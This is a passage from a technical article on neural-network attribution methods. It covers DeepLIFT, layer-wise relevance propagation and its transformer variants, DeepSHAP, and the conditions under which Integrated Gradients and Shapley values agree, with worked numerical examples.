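m = ( h(z) − h(z⁰) ) / ( z − z⁰ )

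Shrikumar and colleagues call this ratio a multiplier. The backward pass combines multipliers the way ordinary backpropagation combines gradients, multiplying them along each path through the network and summing over the paths. A feature's final score is its total multiplier times its difference from the baseline. If z is very close to z⁰, the rule uses the gradient instead, to avoid dividing by a number near zero.

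In the saturated example, z = 1 − x goes from 1 at the baseline to −1 at the input, while its ReLU goes from 1 to 0. The multiplier is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 1/2. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the score of x is 1/2 times its distance of 2 from the baseline, which is 1. This matches the Integrated Gradients score and takes only one backward pass.

The Rescale rule can hide the role of a feature when positive and negative effects cancel. For example, a network can compute the smaller of two numbers as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (3, 1) with a baseline of zero, the output is 1. The ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 1. Rescale therefore gives x₁ a contribution of 3 − 3 = 0 and gives x₂ the whole 1. But raising either number alone from zero leaves the output at 0, so the Shapley values are 1/2 each.

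Shrikumar and colleagues therefore offer a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats the total positive and total negative contributions to a neuron as two players and computes their Shapley values. Here the contributions to the ReLU's input are +3 and −1. Adding +3 first raises the ReLU's output by 3, and adding it after −1 raises the output by 2, so its share is the average, 2.5. The share of −1 is −0.5. The attributions are then 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, which match the Shapley values. They do not match for every network, because the rule groups contributions by sign instead of treating each input as a separate player.

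### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts with the output itself rather than its difference from a baseline, and passes it back through the network as "relevance". Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its weighted sum. This repeats layer by layer until all the relevance has reached the features. The resulting scores show how much each feature's value contributed to the output.

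Let aᵢ be the value of neuron i, wᵢⱼ its weight in neuron j of the next layer, and zⱼ the weighted sum in neuron j, including the bias. The epsilon rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢwᵢⱼ / ( zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ) ) ] · Rⱼ

With ε = 0, this rule divides relevance in proportion to the contributions. It works badly when large contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron receives +100 and −99, its sum is 1, so it passes back 100 times its relevance to one input and −99 times to the other. A positive ε keeps the denominator away from zero but also makes some relevance disappear. *Robust Explainability* (2021) describes this loss as intended, with ε absorbing relevance where the contributions are weak or contradictory.

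The gamma rule favours positive weights. It adds γ times each positive weight to that weight and leaves negative weights alone, writing w⁺ for the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) ] · Rⱼ

The alpha-beta rule divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ α·(aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ(aₖwₖⱼ)⁺ − β·(aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / Σₖ(aₖwₖⱼ)⁻ ] · Rⱼ

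The superscript ⁻ means that only negative contributions are kept, and α − β = 1 so the total relevance stays the same. The table applies these rules to one neuron with a relevance of 4, no bias, and two inputs that contribute +6 and −2.

| Rule | To the +6 input | To the −2 input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, ε = 0 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 4.8 | −1.6 | 3.2 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 4.8 | −0.8 | 4 |
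| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 8 | −4 | 4 |

As γ grows, the gamma rule approaches the rule with β = 0, which gives no input negative relevance. Users can choose a different rule and parameter for each layer, which makes LRP the most adjustable of these methods.

Removing negative relevance produces cleaner pictures but can discard important information. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found that, of eight methods with modified backward rules, only DeepLIFT gave explanations that depended on the parameters of the later layers, where a classifier separates one class from another.

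Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other one. If all the relevance starts on the left, the split is (0.6, 0.4) after one layer and (0.504, 0.496) after three. If it all starts on the right, these values are reversed. Two classes that start on opposite sides therefore end up with almost the same explanation. Repeated averaging with positive shares has this effect in general, but negative contributions, which the epsilon rule keeps, can prevent it.

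### Backpropagation with modified slopes

Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and LRP with the epsilon rule are ordinary backpropagation with a different slope at each nonlinear step. In a network that never multiplies one neuron's value by another's, the gradient is the sum, over all routes from a feature to the output, of the product of the weights and slopes h′(z) along each route. Replacing only h′(z) with another ratio gives DeepLIFT or LRP.

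| Method | Slope at each nonlinear step | Final multiplication by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | h′(z) | xᵢ |
| LRP, epsilon rule | h(z) / z | xᵢ |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | ( h(z) − h(z⁰) ) / ( z − z⁰ ) | xᵢ − bᵢ |

For LRP, the proof goes layer by layer and assumes that ε is small enough to ignore. The output neuron has relevance h(z). The epsilon rule gives input i the fraction aᵢwᵢ/z of that relevance, so its share is the input's value aᵢ times the weight wᵢ and the modified slope h(z)/z. Each further layer contributes another weight and modified slope as factors, and at the input layer aᵢ is the feature xᵢ.

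This makes both methods easy to program, since a developer only has to override the gradient of the activation functions. For ReLU, h(z)/z is 1 if z is positive and 0 if it is negative, which is the same as the ordinary slope. In a ReLU network, LRP with a very small ε is therefore the same as gradient × input. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches the same conclusion in a different way.

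So the epsilon rule does not fix the saturation problem in these networks. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, it gives x a score of 0 and attributes the whole output to the constant 1. In ReLU networks, DeepLIFT avoids the problem but LRP with the epsilon rule does not, although Sundararajan and colleagues say that both methods avoid it.

The epsilon rule can do worse with other activation functions. The sigmoid function equals 0.5 at z = 0, and its true slope is never more than 0.25, but at z = 0.01 the ratio h(z)/z is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP then concentrated its scores on a few features and did not produce meaningful attributions.

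DeepLIFT's slope can be interpreted naturally as the average slope of one neuron between the baseline and the input, while Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the whole network. In experiments by Ancona and colleagues, the two methods usually gave very similar results, and DeepLIFT took much less computation. The exception was a recurrent text network that multiplies the values of neurons together.

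The running example has the same problem, because it multiplies x₁ by x₂². The Rescale rule gives the squaring step a multiplier of 4/2 = 2. If the multiplication keeps its ordinary gradient, both factors get full credit for their product. The scores are then (5, 4), which sum to 9 instead of 5, so DeepLIFT loses completeness.

### DeepSHAP and the cost of chaining

Shapley values solve the problem for a single product by splitting the product between its factors. DeepSHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, extends this to a whole network. It computes exact Shapley values for each small component and divides them by the differences between the component's inputs and their baseline values. It then chains the resulting multipliers as DeepLIFT does. To use a background dataset, it repeats the calculation for each row and averages the results.

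This is fast because the components are simple. A weighted sum is a linear model, whose shares are easy to compute. When a nonlinear function has only one input, that input gets all the credit, which is the Rescale rule. For the maximum of n inputs, Lundberg and Lee found an algorithm that takes about n² steps. If the inputs are 5, 4 and 0 and the baseline is zero, the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0, whereas the gradient would assign all 5 units to the largest input.

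*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) extends the method to chains of different models, such as a neural network whose outputs feed a tree ensemble. It uses DeepLIFT for the network, Interventional TreeSHAP for the trees and exact values for linear models, and passes the results back from one model to the next.

Exact Shapley values for every component do not give exact Shapley values for the whole. Take the product x₁·x₂·x₃ with all three features equal to 1 and a baseline of zero. The features are interchangeable, so the Shapley values are 1/3 each. A network has to compute the product in two steps, and there is more than one way to do it:

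- (x₁·x₂)·x₃: the last multiplication gives half the credit to x₃ and half to x₁·x₂. The earlier one splits that half equally, so the result is (1/4, 1/4, 1/2).
- x₁·(x₂·x₃): half the credit goes to x₁, and the other two features share the rest, so the result is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

The error comes from treating x₁·x₂ as a single player. The output appears only when the last feature arrives, so each feature's Shapley value is the proportion of orders in which it comes last. With three players, x₃ comes last in a third of the orders, but merging x₁ and x₂ into one player raises this to half. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* calls the chaining step a linear approximation, and Chen and colleagues describe DeepSHAP's results as biased estimates of Shapley values. Averaging over more background rows does not remove this bias.

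In the running example, DeepSHAP's result depends on how the model computes the function. If the model computes x₁ + x₁·(x₂²), DeepSHAP splits the product equally and gives (3, 2), which happens to match the Shapley values. If the model computes x₁ + (x₁·x₂)·x₂ instead, x₂ gets half of the product's 4 units directly and another quarter through x₁·x₂. The result is then (2, 3), which makes x₂ the more important feature.

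The same thing can happen without any multiplication. Sundararajan and colleagues give two ReLU networks that produce the same output for every input:

- ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )
- ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

At the input (3, 1), both networks output 1. With a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for the upper network and (2, −1) for the lower one. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give (1.5, −0.5) for both.

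A method has implementation invariance if it always gives the same attributions to networks that compute the same function. The gradient has this property because the chain rule gives the same result however we divide a function into steps. Average slopes do not follow the chain rule when there are several inputs, so DeepLIFT, LRP in general and DeepSHAP lack the property. Shapley values have it because they depend only on the model's outputs. So if a fixed set of layer rules gives different attributions for two equivalent networks, the attributions for at least one of them must differ from its Shapley values.

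How much this matters for a trained network is an empirical question, since the user has only one version of the network to explain. Chen and colleagues describe one way to reduce the bias, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), which passes probability distributions through the network instead of single values. DASP was less biased than DeepLIFT in an empirical study, but it supports fewer types of layer.

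### Rules for transformers

LRP's rules assume that each neuron adds up inputs with fixed weights. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain other operations. In an attention layer, each token has a query, a key and a value, all lists of numbers. The layer multiplies a token's query by the keys of the other tokens to get scores, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The layer then averages the tokens' values using these weights. Elsewhere, layer normalisation rescales each token's numbers by their mean and spread.

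Normalisation is one step where the usual rules break down. Doubling all of a token's numbers before normalisation leaves the result essentially unchanged, so the gradient in that direction is zero. The gradient × input scores therefore sum to zero, and all the relevance disappears. Treating the mean and spread as constants makes the step linear, which lets the relevance pass through.

Ameen Ali and colleagues applied this approach to attention as well in 2022. Their method, often called CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends relevance only through the values. This is stable, but it gives words no credit for their effect on the attention weights. If one word causes the model to attend to another, only the second word, whose content the model copies, gets credit through that layer.

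Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, also send relevance through the softmax and the query-key products. For a product of two computed quantities, AttnLRP gives each factor half the relevance, which is the Shapley division with a baseline of zero. For softmax, it replaces the function with a linear approximation at the current scores. If sᵢ is the weight that softmax computes from score xᵢ, the rule is

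Rᵢ(score) = xᵢ · ( Rᵢ(weight) − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ(weight) )

Suppose two scores of 1.1 and 0 give weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and only the first weight has relevance, equal to 1. The first score then gets a relevance of 1.1·(1 − 0.75), or about 0.28, and the second gets 0. AttnLRP assigns the rest to a constant term and does not pass it on to the scores. This is reasonable because the first weight would still be 0.5 if both scores were zero.

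The whole calculation takes about as much compute as one backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP identified influential inputs better than earlier methods on language models such as LLaMa 2 and Mixtral 8x7b, and on vision transformers. They found that Integrated Gradients did not solve noisy gradients in large transformers. But the product rule has the same weakness as DeepSHAP. If a model multiplies three quantities, the result of splitting equally at each step depends on the order of the multiplications.

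Researchers still disagree about whether relevance should pass through the attention weights. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares AttnLRP with CP-LRP and finds that LRP scores can differ from the results of ablating one token at a time. Ablation measures the model's behaviour directly, although it does not give Shapley values. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that DAVE, a 2026 method for vision transformers, returns to holding the attention weights and normalisation statistics fixed.

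A transformer needs separate information about the position of each token, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier methods fail to assign relevance to position. With earlier methods, every new type of layer also needs its own rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses this with DynamicLRP, which defines rules for the elementary operations that make up layers, so a new architecture needs no new rules if it uses only known operations.

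Because the scores take little computation, researchers have also begun to use them inside other systems. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) trains a transformer to forecast time series, then averages the size of its LRP scores to estimate which series influence which. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) computes AttnLRP scores for the tokens of models that read images and text, and uses the scores to reduce false statements while the models are running.

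Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, combine gradient-based explanations with Shapley values. They keep one token in the input, treat its AttnLRP score as the payoff of a game among the other tokens, and compute a Shapley value for each of those tokens. These values show how much each token raised or lowered the score. In a small transformer that adds integers, AttnLRP gave a minus sign and the number after it scores of opposite sign, and the Shapley values showed that the minus sign had added 5.38 to the number's score. The method needs more computation than AttnLRP alone because it runs a separate AttnLRP pass for every coalition of tokens it tries.

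## When gradient methods and Shapley values give the same answer

The running example is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₁·x₂², with (1, 2) as the input to explain and (0, 0) as the baseline. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients rank its two features in opposite orders.

| Method | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7/3 | 8/3 | 5 |

Both pairs satisfy completeness, and both are exact, so sampling error can't explain the difference. Both methods give x₁ the 1 unit it produces alone, but they divide the 4 units from the product x₁·x₂² differently. Shapley values give half to each feature, while Integrated Gradients gives two thirds to x₂. Baniecki and colleagues use the same function as a test case, and their formulas give these proportions for any input when the baseline is zero. The gap widens with a higher power of x₂. For x₁·x₂⁹,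 Shapley values still split the product equally, but Integrated Gradients gives x₂ nine tenths.

### A gradient formula for Shapley values

Shapley values are also an average gradient along a straight line, but of a different function, the multilinear extension, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1972. Suppose each feature i is present with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The multilinear extension F(p₁, …, p_d) is the expected value of the resulting coalition. "Multilinear" means that F changes at a constant rate in each pᵢ when the other probabilities are fixed.

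In the running example the four coalitions have values 0, 1, 0 and 5, so

F(p₁, p₂) = p₁·(1 − p₂)·1 + p₁·p₂·5 = p₁ + 4·p₁·p₂

The rate ∂F/∂pᵢ is the expected marginal contribution of feature i to a random coalition of the other features. To turn this into a Shapley value, let every feature arrive at a random time between 0 and 1. All orders of arrival are then equally likely. If feature i arrives at time t, each of the others is already present with probability t. Averaging over all orders is therefore the same as averaging the rate over t, with every probability equal to t:

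φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂pᵢ (t, …, t) dt

The rates in the example are 1 + 4p₂ and 4p₁. On the diagonal, where both probabilities equal t, they are 1 + 4t and 4t, which average 3 and 2 as t goes from 0 to 1.

Integrated Gradients does the same calculation on the network itself. Let pᵢ now be the fraction of the way that feature i has moved from the baseline to the explained input, so x₁ = p₁ and x₂ = 2p₂. The network's output is then

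G(p₁, p₂) = p₁ + p₁·(2p₂)² = p₁ + 4·p₁·p₂²

Its rates on the diagonal are 1 + 4t² and 8t², which average 7/3 and 8/3.

F and G are equal when each pᵢ is 0 or 1, which gives the four mixtures of input and baseline. They differ in between because F averages the network's outputs on those mixtures, while G runs the network once on an intermediate input. At (1/2, 1/2), F is 1.5, while G runs the network at (0.5, 1) and gets 1. In F, x₂ is 0 in two of the mixtures and 2 in the other two, so x₂² averages 2, whereas in G x₂ is 1 and x₂² is 1.

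In the original units, F is x₁ + 2·x₁·x₂, the model mentioned earlier that has the same coalition values as the running example. Integrated Gradients gives (3, 2) for that model. So the Shapley values of any model are the Integrated Gradients of its multilinear extension. This doesn't make them faster to compute, because computing F directly requires the value of every coalition.

### Models on which the two methods agree

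*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that the two methods agree on additive models and on products of distinct features.

An additive model is a sum of functions of one feature each, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d). Switching feature i from its baseline value bᵢ to its actual value xᵢ changes the output by fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(bᵢ), whatever the other features' values, so this difference is the feature's Shapley value. Integrated Gradients adds up the output's rate of change with respect to feature i as the feature moves from bᵢ to xᵢ. In an additive model, that rate depends only on feature i, so the total is the same difference. This holds however curved the individual functions are, provided they have no jumps.

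The proof for the product x₁·x₂·…·x_d takes a little more algebra. Integrated Gradients gives feature j

(xⱼ − bⱼ) · ∫₀¹ Π [ (1 − α)·bᵢ + α·xᵢ ] dα

where the product Π runs over every feature i other than j. Multiplying out the brackets means taking either (1 − α)·bᵢ or α·xᵢ from each one. Let S be the coalition of features for which we take α·xᵢ. The term for S contains the actual values of the features in S, the baseline values of the rest, and the factor

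α^|S| · (1 − α)^(d − 1 − |S|)

The integral of this factor from 0 to 1 is |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d!, which is the weight of S in the Shapley formula. The rest of the term, multiplied by (xⱼ − bⱼ), is the marginal contribution of j to S. Adding the terms for all coalitions gives the Shapley value.

Because both methods are linear, they also agree on any weighted sum of these pieces. This includes linear regression, models with terms such as x₁·x₂ or x₁·x₂·x₃, and models that sum a separate curve for each feature. The agreement doesn't extend to x₁·x₂², where x₂ appears twice in the product.

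Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, give the example of a firm whose spending on a foreign good is the amount it buys times the price times the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the gradient at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which sum to 130.5, although spending rose by only 86. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both attribute about 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, which sum to 86.

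For such models, the gradient method also needs very few gradients to be exact. If a model contains only single features and products of two distinct features, its gradient changes at a constant rate along the line, so the gradient at the midpoint equals the average. Multiplying that one gradient by each feature's difference from the baseline gives exact Shapley values for any number of features. Products of three features require gradients at two suitably placed points.

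A neural network trained on data from such a function only approximates it, so the two methods can differ somewhat on the network even when they agree on the true function. Feng and colleagues found this in simulations.

### Where the agreement ends

Sun and Sundararajan also prove the converse. If the two methods agree on a smooth function for every baseline and input, the function must be a weighted sum of products of distinct features, plus a separate function of each feature.

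With two features, the proof can be pictured on a rectangle, with x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical axis. The baseline is the lower left corner and the explained input is the upper right. Adding the features one at a time follows two edges from the baseline to the input, while Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal.

The mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ measures how strongly the features interact at each point, and its integral over the whole rectangle is their joint effect. The path along the lower and right-hand edges assigns all of the joint effect to x₂, because x₁ is already at its full value when x₂ starts to change. The path along the other two edges assigns it all to x₁. Shapley values average the results from these two paths, which splits the joint effect equally. The diagonal path assigns x₂ the part of the integral from above the diagonal and x₁ the part from below.

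In the running example, the mixed derivative is 2x₂, so the interaction is stronger near the top of the rectangle. The triangle above the diagonal contains 8/3 of the 4 units, and the triangle below it contains the other 4/3. For x₁·x₂, the mixed derivative is the same everywhere, so each triangle contains half the total.

The methods therefore agree on a two-feature model whenever the triangles balance. They can balance at one input without balancing at others, for example when the features are interchangeable and have equal values. But if they balance for every rectangle, the mixed derivative must be constant, so the model must be one of the functions in the theorem. For models with more features, Sun and Sundararajan apply the same argument to each pair while holding the rest fixed.

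In a ReLU network, features interact only at the kinks, the boundaries where a neuron switches on or off. If no kink crosses the region between baseline and input, the network is linear there, and multiplying a single gradient by the differences between input and baseline gives the same answer as both methods. If kinks cross the region, the answers depend on which side of the straight line from baseline to input the kinks fall.

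Jumps are worse for gradient methods than kinks. Suppose a model outputs 1 when x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, and the Shapley value of x is 1. Integrated Gradients assigns 0 to x because the gradient is zero on both sides of the jump. A decision tree's output changes only in such jumps, so Feng and colleagues recommend baseline Shapley values as the more widely applicable method. They add that one attempt to extend Integrated Gradients to functions with jumps uses baseline Shapley values at the jumps.

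### Splitting features into small pieces

Redefining the players can also reconcile the two methods. Sundararajan and Najmi divide each feature's move from baseline to input into m equal steps and treat each step as a separate player. They then compute the players' Shapley values and add up those that belong to the same feature. When m is large, nearly every random order of the steps moves the features almost together, close to the straight line from baseline to input. For a smooth function, the result approaches Integrated Gradients as m grows.

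The running example shows how fast this happens. At time t each of the m pieces of x₂ is present with probability t. The average value of x₂ is 2t for any m, but its square averages

4t² + 4t·(1 − t)/m

The second term comes from randomness in how many pieces have arrived, and it shrinks as the pieces get smaller. Integrating along the diagonal gives totals of 7/3 + 2/(3m) for x₁ and 8/3 − 2/(3m) for x₂.

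| Pieces per feature | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Shapley values) | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 2.60 |
| 100 | 2.34 | 2.66 |
| Limit (Integrated Gradients) | 2.33 | 2.67 |

The ranking reverses after four pieces, so whether x₁ or x₂ is more important depends on whether we think of a feature as something a model either has or lacks, or as a quantity that can be partly present. The presence of a word in a document fits the first description better, and the brightness of a pixel fits the second.

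Something similar happens when the features are small and numerous. In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) study networks that predict physical processes such as fluid flow from measurements on a grid. Each grid point is a player, so a finer grid has more players, each with a smaller share. In their framework, the limiting answer is a density over space, obtained by integrating a gradient along a diagonal. In one test, they estimated Shapley values on grids of 32 and 128 points and multiplied them by the number of points to make the grids comparable. The scaled values from the finer grid were closer to the density.

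That convergence depends on what the model responds to. The theory of Stiller and colleagues covers smooth models whose output depends only on how much of each of several regions a coalition contains. In such a model, keeping a random half of the points has nearly the same effect as keeping every point at half strength. An image classifier that reacts to fine texture may behave differently, because deleting a random half of the pixels creates a speckle pattern that dimming the image does not. Integrated Gradients may therefore not be close to the pixels' Shapley values, even when the image has a great many pixels.

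One can also move between the methods without splitting anything. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, put the features in a random order, switch them on in groups, and use Integrated Gradients to divide each group's effect among its members. They then average over all orders. This gives baseline Shapley values when each group has one feature, and Integrated Gradients when a single group contains every feature.

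### Two disagreements in detail

Two small functions show why disagreement between the methods matters. Sundararajan and Najmi use both, with (5, 1) as the input to explain and (0, 0) as the baseline.

The cube of a sum, (x₁ + x₂)³, has an output of 6³ = 216. Both features have the same rate of change, 3·(x₁ + x₂)², and its average along the line is 36. Multiplying by the distances of 5 and 1 gives Integrated Gradients of 180 and 36. The Shapley values also use the outputs with only one feature present, which are 125 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Adding x₁ raises the output by 125 if it comes first and by 215 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 170. The Shapley value of x₂ is the average of 1 and 91, which is 46.

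The function treats every unit of input alike, whether it comes from x₁ or x₂. Integrated Gradients assigns 36 to each of the six units, while Shapley values assign 34 per unit to x₁ and 46 to the single unit of x₂. If five separate features supplied the five units of x₁, all six features would be interchangeable and each would have a Shapley value of 36. The Shapley values therefore depend on whether the five units count as one feature or five.

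The minimum min(x₁, x₂) produces a sharper disagreement. Suppose a bank lends the smaller of two amounts, x₁ supported by the applicant's income and x₂ supported by the collateral. At (5, 1) the loan is 1. Along the line from the baseline (0, 0) to this point, x₂ is always smaller than x₁, so the gradient is 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, and Integrated Gradients gives (0, 1). The Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2), because the loan is zero when either feature is zero, so neither feature contributes anything alone.

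The split by location gives the same result. The features interact only along the kink x₁ = x₂. Inside the rectangle, the kink runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), entirely above the rectangle's diagonal, so all of the joint effect goes to x₂.

The February 2020 version of Sundararajan and Najmi's paper gives different baseline Shapley values for the minimum, 2.5 for x₁ and −1.5 for x₂. These do not follow from the paper's own definition with a baseline of zero. Under that definition, x₂ can't have a negative share, because raising it from zero never lowers the minimum. The values would follow if an absent feature were dropped from the minimum altogether, so that x₁ alone gave 5 and x₂ alone gave 1.

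The two methods suit different questions. An applicant who wants a larger loan should look at Integrated Gradients, because only more collateral would help. Someone who wants to know what the loan depended on may prefer Shapley values, because the bank would have lent nothing without both amounts. Integrated Gradients is also unstable when the two amounts are close. It gives all the credit to x₂ at (1.01, 1) and to x₁ at (1, 1.01), while Shapley values split the credit equally at both inputs.

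### Proportionality and demand monotonicity

Baseline Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both satisfy versions of the four classical Shapley axioms for models with continuous features, so these axioms don't determine which method to use. Schut and colleagues prove that their method, which ranges from baseline Shapley values to Integrated Gradients depending on group size, satisfies the same eight axioms at every group size, including completeness, linearity and implementation invariance.

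The axioms that do separate the methods come from economics. In a cost-sharing problem, several people each demand some amount of a good and must divide the cost of producing the total. The Aumann-Shapley method, from a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, raises all demands together in proportion and charges each person the marginal cost of their demand along the way. The Shapley-Shubik method, named after Shapley and Martin Shubik, adds people's whole demands one at a time, charges each person for the increase in cost, and averages the charges over all orders. Integrated Gradients generalises the Aumann-Shapley method, and baseline Shapley values generalise the Shapley-Shubik method.

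Both methods satisfy affine scale invariance, which means that changing the unit or the zero point of a feature leaves the attributions unchanged. A temperature gets the same share in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Sundararajan and Najmi combine this property and the four classical ones with either of two further axioms:

- Proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the shares are proportional to the features' values. Adding this axiom leaves only Integrated Gradients.
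- Demand monotonicity: if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it also never lowers that feature's share. Adding this axiom leaves only baseline Shapley values.

Both results need minor technical conditions. The theorems behind them concern cost sharing, where the baseline is zero and more demand never reduces the cost. To apply the theorems to models, Sundararajan and Najmi shift each feature so its baseline is zero, and reverse its direction if its value is then negative. They then write the model as the difference between two functions that never decrease. Linearity lets them explain the two functions separately and subtract the results.

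The case for proportionality is that identical units should be treated identically, as in the cube example. Proportionality also has a natural meaning for a single neuron with output h(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c), where Integrated Gradients divides the change in output in proportion to each feature's weight times its change, as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule does. Shapley values generally do not divide it this way. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 5) at (5, 1), with a baseline of zero, the output is 1. Integrated Gradients gives 5/6 to x₁ and 1/6 to x₂, while Shapley values give each 1/2 because changing either feature alone leaves the output at zero.

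Sundararajan and Najmi find the proportional shares "a bit more principled" for the cube. They also point out that proportionality, together with the other axioms, requires a smooth path from baseline to input. For an image with a black baseline, Integrated Gradients therefore runs the network on darker copies of the image, whereas Shapley values require mixtures of black and original pixels, which look less realistic. But Sun and Sundararajan cite the economists Eric Friedman and Hervé Moulin's argument that proportionality is a rather unnatural axiom because it applies only to some of the cases a method must handle.

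The argument for demand monotonicity is that a person who demands more should not pay less. In the bank example, Integrated Gradients violates this. Suppose the collateral supports a loan of 1 and the amount supported by income rises from 0.9 to 1.1. The loan rises from 0.9 to 1, but the part that Integrated Gradients attributes to income falls from 0.9 to zero, because collateral has become the limiting factor. The Shapley value of income rises from 0.45 to 0.5. Someone comparing explanations over time would probably find the Shapley values less confusing.

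Another argument for Shapley values is that the Shapley-Shubik method is unaffected by any recoding that preserves the order of a feature's values, a result Sun and Sundararajan credit to the economists Sprumont and Wang. This holds because the method uses only a feature's values at the baseline and at the explained input. Integrated Gradients also uses the values in between, so nonlinear recodings can change its attributions. Suppose x₂ in the running example is the side length of a square plot of land. If the dataset recorded the area instead, the feature would be u = x₂² = 4 and the same model would be x₁ + x₁·u. Integrated Gradients would then give (3, 2) instead of (7/3, 8/3), so the more important feature would change although every prediction stayed the same. This matters in practice because data scientists routinely take logarithms or squares of table columns.

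How much the uniqueness theorems should count is debatable, because they require a method to satisfy the axioms on all functions, whereas someone explaining a network has only one. Sun and Sundararajan point out that several methods can satisfy all the axioms on a single function. In the running example, Integrated Gradients satisfies demand monotonicity, since with a zero baseline its shares are x₁ + x₁·x₂²/3 and 2·x₁·x₂²/3, and both grow with their own feature. More generally, the economist James Redekop noted that the Aumann-Shapley method satisfies demand monotonicity whenever marginal costs increase. A user who cares about this property could check whether Integrated Gradients violates it on their network before computing Shapley values.

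### Each method as a local fit

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) compares the methods without using axioms. It treats an attribution as a simple model, usually linear, that approximates the network near the explained input. Methods differ in which altered inputs they use to fit this model, called the neighbourhood, and in how they measure its error. The paper shows that eight popular methods match this description, though DeepLIFT does not.

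For Kernel SHAP, the neighbourhood consists of mixtures of the input and a zero baseline, and the error is the squared difference between the outputs of the network and the linear model. For Integrated Gradients, the neighbourhood is the line from zero to the input, and the error is the squared difference between the two models' gradients. A linear model's gradient is constant, and the constant that minimises the squared error is the network's average gradient along the line. If we measure each feature as a fraction of its distance from the baseline, these averages are the Integrated Gradients scores.

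The other gradient methods differ mainly in the neighbourhood they use. Shrinking the line to a short piece next to the input gives gradient × input. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, so its neighbourhood is a cloud of points around the input. Shrinking that cloud to a single point gives the plain gradient.

The table shows how both answers in the running example score by both standards. The middle column gives the sum of the squared errors, on the two coalitions with one feature, of a linear model that is exact for the empty and full coalitions. The last column gives the average squared difference in gradients along the line.

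| Attribution | Error on coalitions | Error in gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (3, 2) | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Integrated Gradients (7/3, 8/3) | 8.89 | 7.11 |

Each attribution is the best possible by its own standard and somewhat worse by the other, but neither fits the function well.

Han and colleagues prove that every method faces this kind of trade-off. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its worst error is at least as large as the worst error of the best linear model for the whole function. That error is large for a network that is far from linear. They conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without first choosing a neighbourhood.

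To help choose a method, they propose that if the network is linear, the method should recover it exactly. For continuous features, this favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which return the weights of a linear model. Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. But the test favours one purpose over another. For the investor in the earlier example, the weights show where to put the next dollar, while the products show where the final capital came from. A method that divides credit for a prediction has to fail the test, because it should give different answers for two people who invested different amounts, even when the model is the same.

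## How close cheap attributions come to Shapley values in experiments

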